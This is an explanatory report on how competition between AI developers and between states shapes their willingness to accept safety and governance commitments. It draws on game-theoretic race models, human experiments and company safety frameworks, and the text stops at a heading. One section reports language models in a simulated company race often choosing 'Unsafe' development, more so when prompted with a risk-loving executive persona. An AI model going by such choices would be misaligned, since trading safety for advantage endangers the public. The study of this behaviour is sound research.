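# How Competition Between AI Developers and Between States Affects Their Willingness to Accept Governance Commitments

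## Who is competing and what they are asked to accept

AI governance is the body of rules, promises and institutions that limit how companies and states develop, test, release and use artificial intelligence (AI). A governance commitment is a single promise or legal duty of this kind, such as a safety test before release, an outside audit or a cap on the speed of development. Nearly all commitments take time or money, and competition adds the risk that a rival that has not accepted the limit may pull ahead. An actor can make a unilateral commitment, which it accepts whatever its rivals do, or a conditional commitment, which it accepts only if rivals accept or keep a comparable one. Its choice depends a good deal on what it stands to lose, which differs between competitors.

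### The competitors

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet built. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI researchers in 2021; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which took over the developer xAI in early 2026. They compete for customers, researchers, chips, and capital.

*Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, although growth had slowed under pressure from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. The company had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate would total $68 billion,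 slightly less than the amount due by then. With commitments that large, the company cannot easily delay a release by six months while its customers go elsewhere. It has some protection from impatient shareholders because the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share and because, as a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to weigh its safety mission alongside returns.

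Investors are betting on continued success. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and ended its first trading day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its closest rival, OpenAI, reportedly raised funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

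The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, whose best models trail the strongest American ones by some months. Most of them publish open weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, adapt and run their models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest such model in the world, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Over six months, Alibaba's Qwen was downloaded more than 3 billion times from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Zhang's *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026). Chinese models made up 41 percent of the platform's downloads over a year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes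 global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). These sources are Chinese state outlets, but the download counts come from an American platform.

EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives an estimate of $11 billion for the six companies' combined annual revenue, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Open weights are part of the reason for the gap. 张 (2026), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, describes one example, drawing on work by the research group Epoch AI. In August 2026 Zhipu began selling access to its model GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and published the weights at the same time. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to the same model. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu, and within 20 days Zhipu's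 share of the traffic had fallen from 88 to 22 percent.

Firms that publish their model weights gain reach more than income, and conditions on release are likely to hurt them most. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so any test or audit has to come first, and waiting for it delays the release that brings these firms users.

The American and Chinese governments compete for military and economic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the military argument and then disputes it. The argument is that the first state to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive advantage over every other military, even those with nuclear deterrents. The paper adds that the dominant view in US politics at the time was less specific and favoured a general technological lead over China.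 On the economic side, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* ties roughly 40 percent of the US stock market to hopes for AI. Chinese state media present open models as affordable tools for less developed countries. This is publicity, but China does stand to benefit from foreign users who build on its technology. Other states matter mostly as markets, rule-makers (the European Union), testers of models (Britain), and suppliers of chips and chip-making machines (Taiwan and the Netherlands).

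Companies and governments seldom race separately. In most of the simulation games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), states raced through companies. Players in a game may not act as governments would, but the arrangement seems to resemble the real one, in which each of the two governments has the power to restrain firms on which its own standing partly depends.

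### Kinds of commitment

The commitments on offer run, roughly from weakest to strongest, from a company's own policy to a treaty.

| Kind | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | One company, which can rewrite it | The company, sometimes with reviewers it has hired | Reputation and staff goodwill; at times a legal claim over misleading statements |
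| Joint pledge | The companies that sign | Usually nobody with powers; journalists and researchers compare words with conduct | Reputation, and the other signers' readiness to keep their side |
| Summit declaration | Governments, politically but not legally | Usually nobody | Diplomatic embarrassment |
| Domestic law | Every company within the state's reach | Regulators and courts | Fines, damages, orders to stop |
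| Bilateral agreement | Two states | Each side watches the other, through intelligence or agreed inspections | The other side's restraint |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | The other parties, or an inspectorate if the treaty creates one | Legal claims, sanctions, and the restraint of everyone else |

A company's own policy is usually a safety framework, a published document that specifies which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Katzke and Futerman class public statements of this general sort as relatively weak commitment devices, because an actor that breaks its word risks only a loss of credibility and some social penalty.

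The order in the table is not strict. A company that breaks a domestic statute may well face a heavier penalty than a state that breaks a treaty, because no court has authority over a state unless the state has agreed to it. But a statute does not bind companies abroad, except where they sell into the country that passed it. This is a problem for companies and states under competitive pressure, because the steps they can take without a rival's consent, such as adopting a policy or passing a law, do little to restrain that rival. An agreement that does restrain the rival requires both the rival's consent and verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps its commitments.

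In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers the same choice for a halt in development. Each company could decide for itself whether to pause, the companies could sign a formal agreement, each could contract separately with a shared auditor whose tests trigger a pause, or a statute could compel them all. Felstead thinks leaving the decision to each company would achieve little. A formal agreement or a shared auditor would have more force, but both raise problems under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. A statute would largely avoid those problems, but Felstead sees no sign that one is imminent.

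### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers a simple way to show when restraint is worthwhile. In this model, two rivals each choose between racing, which means developing as fast as possible, and restraint, which covers testing, delay, and pacing. Pacing means deliberately holding development to a speed that safety work can match. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one side, and the other side's are symmetric.

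| Own choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in the stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does one point better by racing than by restraining, whatever its rival does. Racing earns 4 points instead of 3 if the rival restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by restraining. Greater confidence that the rival will restrain does not change the incentive to race. If *p* is the probability that the rival will restrain, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is one point more at every value of *p*.

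The stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma, changes only the payoff for racing alone. It falls from 4 to 2 because a side that wins with an unsafe system is also harmed by it. Racing is then worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, and restraint is worth more whenever *p* is above one half. The game has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

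Whether a developer or a state faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on its estimate of the danger. Suppose that racing alone brings a prize of 4 if all goes well and a loss of 16 if the system causes a disaster, with the other payoffs unchanged. An actor that puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent values racing alone at 3.6, which is more than the 3 from joint restraint, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. At 10 percent, the value drops to 2 and the actor is in a stag hunt. The switch comes at 5 percent. Two rivals with the same technology and the same prize can therefore be playing different games. The less worried one will race in any case, and the other, knowing this, does better to race as well.

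In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model of two states. When the harm from losing control of ASI seems small compared with the benefit of winning, racing is the only stable outcome. As the perceived harm grows, a joint halt can also become stable. They stress that states act on the harm they perceive, which may differ from the actual harm.

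Authors who favour cooperation tend to choose payoffs that make it easy. Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to joint racing and 0 to restraining alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns 5 to joint restraint, 3 to racing alone and 0 to restraining alone. The substantive claim in both papers is the ranking of outcomes, which rests on the premise that winning the race is itself very dangerous. A state that rejects this premise has no reason to accept the payoffs. Even a state that accepts it may race if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do so. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does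 not. If it considers a Chinese ASI as disastrous as losing control of its own, it builds.

The labs' conduct alone does not show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all developers to pause the training of their largest systems for six months. No lab paused, and Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. A stag hunt with low trust would produce this result, but so would a prisoner's dilemma. Axios, reporting on a 2026 letter by AI company employees, describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. But slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a lab in both games. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that the others would slow down too.

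The game that competitors are playing may also depend on the commitment. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This seems plausible because a shared testing method barely slows competitors down, so they have little to gain by cheating on it, while they have a lot to gain by ignoring a cap on capability.

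### When developers can cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, is an early statement of the problem. It starts from ordinary product safety, where customers, courts and regulators normally penalize carelessness. This is why drug companies do not race to the bottom even though an early launch is valuable to them. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, developers and regulators struggle to measure it, and much of the harm falls on third parties. The first company to market may also secure scarce researchers, data and hardware. If one company cuts its safety work to gain speed, the others fall behind and have reason to cut theirs, until winning is worth little.

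The paper's rule for when restraint pays covers both games. Write *a* for joint restraint, *b* for restraining alone, *c* for racing alone and *d* for joint racing. A company should restrain if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues draw from it five conditions that favour cooperation: High Trust (a higher *p*), Shared Upside (a higher *a*), Low Exposure (a higher *b*, meaning a smaller loss from being the only one to hold back), Low Advantage (a lower *c*) and Shared Downside (a lower *d*).

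Trust alone changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing still yields one point more whatever the rival does. Lowering *c* from 4 to 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, where trust matters. Making only joint racing worse can produce the game of Chicken, in which each side would rather give way than crash but hopes the other will give way first. A law can do more by making restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If it takes 2 points from anyone who races, racing yields only 2 or −1. But if the law binds only one side, that side restrains itself and gets 0 while its rival races and gets 4.

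Askell and colleagues expected close rivals to find cooperation harder, because a small lead is easy to overturn. They expected repeated dealings to make cooperation easier, since a company that cheats can lose its partners' future cooperation. Very rapid progress would weaken this incentive by leaving fewer future dealings. Their argument also assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, though they concede that latecomers often do better because they can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are settled.

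OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarises the practical advice in a paper by Askell and colleagues as four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, more transparency, and incentives to meet standards. All four leave companies free to compete on everything except safety. The paper's evidence from other industries casts doubt on how far such measures can go without government backing. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, has a better record than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because the nuclear body has an agreement with a federal regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

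## What formal models and experiments say about when rivals slow down

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt take their payoffs as given. Fuller models derive the payoffs from features of the race, such as the number of competitors, what they know about each other and how fast safety research advances, so they can show what would have to change before a rival slowed down. Researchers look for equilibria in these models, which are combinations of choices where no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. None of the models measures the real chance of a disaster, so the numbers below are illustrations.

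### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

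A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so at µ = 2 the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team can gain from recklessness.

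Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

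*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. Precautions shrink as teams multiply and as enmity grows. A crowded race weakens the motive for care because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

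| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. But extra teams reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five.

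Surprisingly, teams in this model are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it cuts its precautions far enough to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so with full enmity a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous condition, although it can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and µ are both low.

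*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

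Their model also has a critical market size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it when there are fewer firms than this. With more, firms race even though the expected value is negative. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

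The same cutoff determines how extra resources affect safety. They always bring AGI closer. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire if it hit a small number of firms that would have used some of that power for safety work.

In this model, one firm's caution can spread to the others if it commits credibly. A rival that is certain to move slowly is less likely to finish first, so the others lose less by shifting resources from speed to safety. Everyone may gain, including the firm that made the commitment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a cautious public AI project could similarly lead private competitors to take more care.

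This is probably the best theoretical argument for a unilateral commitment. It runs against the common worry that a company that slows down will lose the market to its rivals. But it depends heavily on the commitment being credible. If rivals expect the company to drop its commitment as soon as they get close, they have no reason to slow down. The argument also assumes that rivals respond to a slower competitor by becoming more careful. A rival that saw a chance to take a permanent lead might speed up instead.

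### Two firms that watch each other

In both of these models, competitors decide once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. They ask whether firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions. It advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The frontier is the leading firm's capability.

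There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Once the frontier rises above it, a disaster may happen at any time. The hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) either stays constant or grows as the gap between the frontier and the threshold widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain above the threshold until safety catches up.

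Before a disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*. Development costs nothing, and the firms ignore any harm to the public.

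Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. Once the firms are level on the safety threshold, both advance at rate *g*, which keeps them safe.

The comparison is easiest when the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level on the threshold and measure the value of each pattern in multiples of current annual profit. Joint pacing is worth

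1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)),

because profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) without risk. Joint racing is worth

1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)),

because profits grow faster but the hazard acts as an extra discount. Take α − β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25. Pacing is then worth 1/0.15, or 6.67. Racing is worth 10 at a hazard of 0.05 a year and only 5 at a hazard of 0.15. The two are equal at 0.10, which corresponds to roughly a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in a year.

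This cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β). Over a year, firms that race gain 0.5 units of capability more than firms that pace. Each unit raises both firms' profits at a rate of 0.2, so the extra growth is 0.10. Racing together is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 0.10.

If a firm is ahead and its rival is certain to race, slowing to the pace of safety means giving up the same 0.5 units a year while the rival gives up none. The firm therefore loses α per unit rather than α − β. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, it loses 0.20 a year by slowing down. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than this, so racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α = 0.20.

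The two cutoffs create three regions. When the hazard is below 0.10, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing is not. Between 0.10 and 0.20, both are equilibria. Above 0.20, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. When the hazard grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same three regions appear.

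The middle region, which resembles a stag hunt, is the most relevant to governance because both firms prefer pacing there but may still race. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival considers slowing down until the rival draws level. If the rival will race throughout, slowing down is worth 0.340 times the leader's initial profit flow, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing at once, so the leader races. In this region, a firm gains from slowing down first only if its rival will follow.

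Each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race. Each paces as long as the other always has, and once either races, both race forever. In the middle region, this threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Pacing then needs no contract or regulator, but each firm must notice quickly when the other speeds up.

Faster safety research also makes firms more likely to pace, since they give up less by doing so. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.04 and 0.08. At a hazard of 0.09, firms would then pace instead of racing. Real companies do some of this research themselves, so they could in principle change the cutoffs, but the model does not allow for this.

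Delay makes cooperation harder, because slowing down may stop being worthwhile for firms that would have benefited from it earlier. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the firms are level but already above the safety threshold. Pausing leaves them exposed and stops their growth until safety catches up. With the numbers used here, racing becomes more valuable than pausing once the frontier is about 0.64 units above the threshold, a gap that safety would take about 15 months to close.

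### Hidden capabilities

Companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, rivals cannot see the model, and it creates neither profit nor risk.

A firm can cheat by racing in secret during the lag, *L*, while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but it cannot recover the lost ground, so the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. A longer lag produces a larger lead and therefore a stronger temptation to cheat.

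With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers unchanged, cheating is worth 10 − 5e^(−0.1*L). With no lag, this is 5, well below the 6.67 from pacing. It rises to 5.9 with a two-year lag and passes 6.67 at a little over four years. The table shows how the longest tolerable lag varies with the hazard.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium patterns without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
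|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | Racing | Pacing never survives |
| 0.11 | 6.25 | Racing and pacing | 0.7 years |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing | 4.1 years |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | Pacing | Any lag |

A lag of several months would therefore matter mainly when the firms only weakly preferred pacing. If they thought the danger barely justified slowing down, eight months of secrecy could undo the arrangement. The assumption that a hidden model creates no risk is also generous, because a company's own staff and systems may use it long before customers do.

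Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator work within the company. In their 2026 model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of punishment discourages it from doing so. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, more information makes a race more dangerous because teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting its own. Publishing capability scores may also make a race more dangerous if competitors have no shared understanding of how to respond.

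### Whether holding back prevents the disaster

The models above mostly concern companies, but Roussel and colleagues model two states. Their central variable, *C*, is the harm from losing control of artificial superintelligence, relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win, but is less likely to.

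Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the outcome depends closely on capability. By the paper's formulas, both states then race when *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Above about 8.9, pausing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does.

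A threshold of *C* = 1.6 is fairly low for a technology that might end human civilization. If the loser of the race keeps 30 percent of the benefit, the threshold for a stable mutual pause falls to about 0.8. An agreement to share the gains could therefore make states more willing to stop, even if they saw the danger no differently.

Unequal capability creates a different difficulty, because the weaker competitor may be harder to persuade. Suppose one state's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost a state gets from racing. The leader will then pause even against a racing rival once *C* reaches about 1.4, but the trailing state will join the pause only once *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses while the other state tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

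*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy successfully gets nearly everything, while a failed deployment ruins both. In this model, making the catastrophe larger does not deter the players from racing.

In a simplified version, a successful deployment is worth 10 to whoever does it first, and there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes each player a loss of 50. A player that deploys first can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50, or −20. If it waits and its rival deploys, it gets none of the prize and still faces the same catastrophe, for an expected −25. It therefore deploys despite the expected loss. Raising the loss from a catastrophe from 50 to 500 lowers both expected values by the same amount, so the player still deploys.

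Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the reason to deploy first is as strong as before. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller disasters would not be effective warnings. The paper's remedies change what each player individually gains or loses. Liability would make the player that deployed an unsafe system pay more than its rival, and sharing the prize would reduce the loss from coming second.

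The two papers make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival will accelerate, so waiting does not prevent a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume that the rival can still choose, so one state's pause can be part of a mutual pause. In the example with a prize of 10, two players who both waited would each get 0, which is far better than −20. The size of the catastrophe matters once a player's restraint can affect whether it happens.

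The model also includes a less convincing reason to pause. A state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, so pausing reduces the danger a little. This is why pausing eventually becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. A real moratorium that stopped development altogether would give up that chance, and the threshold of 8.9 would no longer apply.

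A race that has started can still slow down if the competitors are able to respond to each other, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. So the fact that companies and states are already competing doesn't by itself support Tan's assumption. Tan's argument is strongest for the final decision to deploy a system so powerful that the loser cannot respond, and weaker for the years before that, when rivals release one model after another and can see what the others do.

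### Race games with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race between two companies. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played as one company and repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development, without knowing the other player's choice for that round.

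Choosing Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round. If both companies chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe company 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

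At the end of the race, only a winner could suffer a setback, which would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 90 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45 percent risk.

When the maximum risk was 90 percent, the highest level tested, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each over nine rounds, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. Yet participants at that level chose Safe only 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 44.2 percent when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 36.0 percent when it was 10 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent. A separate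 test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. In one version of the statistical analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that people will restrain themselves if others do, although the association doesn't establish the cause.

The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both sides had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and became so only after the researchers controlled for first-round choices. Simpler analyses show no significant effect of position. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they had not planned these analyses in advance, so a new experiment would have to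 confirm both findings.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models in place of people. The table gives the share of Safe choices for five of the language models, alongside the human results and the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
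|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 0.8% | 2.0% | 98.1% |
| People (from round 2) | 36.0% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 87.7% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 42.3% | 50.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 27.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 19.9% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 16.2% | 29.2% | 37.4% |

The other two, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose Safe 67 and 78 percent of the time, respectively, over the first five rounds. Opus 5 came closest to a sharp response to risk, almost always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. People were far less sensitive to the risk than the evolutionary model predicted, and varied more among themselves than any of the language models did.

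GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to the human one, but its choices followed a different pattern and depended little on what its opponent had just done. Wording could also have a large effect on the results. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way.

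They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older language model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The newer models may have done better, but this result means that a plausible series of moves is poor evidence that a model has understood the incentives.

Races among three to five language models roughly tested the idea that more competitors mean less safety. GPT-5 nano chose Safe 84 percent of the time with three players, 73 percent with four and 78 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 13 and 16 percent. Neither model's rate fell steadily as players were added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the results are only weak evidence against the idea.

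These games cannot show how much competition itself reduces safety, because no human participants played the same game without a rival. The harm also fell only on the winner, whereas most of the formal models are motivated by fear of a disaster that hurts everyone. People willing to gamble with their own £2 might be more or less careful if the other player also stood to lose.

Participants also had much better information than real competitors do. After every round, they saw what the other side had chosen, how far it had advanced and how much risk it had built up. They could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or call on a regulator. Individuals or language models playing for a few minutes also don't face the pressures on companies, which have investors, staff and courts to consider, or on governments, which may face an election before their policies have any effect.

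Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to later versions of the game. Those versions would be more useful for judging governance commitments, because researchers could compare the same race with and without a commitment.

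## Company safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Frontier developers have kept some of their safety commitments and rewritten others while competing for real money. Their record is messier than the results of an experiment played for £2, but it is better evidence of how competition affects commitments. Most of these commitments are in the companies' safety frameworks. The earliest frameworks included little about competitors, but by 2025 several companies had reserved the right to take fewer precautions if a rival took fewer.

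### How a safety framework works

A company's safety framework names a few kinds of severe harm, such as harm from cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to make each one much easier to cause. The company then tests its new models against these thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company cannot release it or, for the most dangerous capabilities, train it any further until matching safeguards are in place.

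The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI publishes one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on the safeguards it has applied.

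Testing leaves a lot to judgment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. This example comes from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. The brief is the fullest comparison of how companies' safety policies take competitors into account.

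Company safety policies can depend on competitors through marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. Companies measure it against a baseline, which might be a world without AI, the models of 2023, or the company's own previous model. Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, because a model's total risk is very hard to estimate. But they worry about companies that use a competitor's model as the baseline, since every careless release by a rival then makes the next careless release look less harmful. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had caused more deaths. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

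### What the companies wrote

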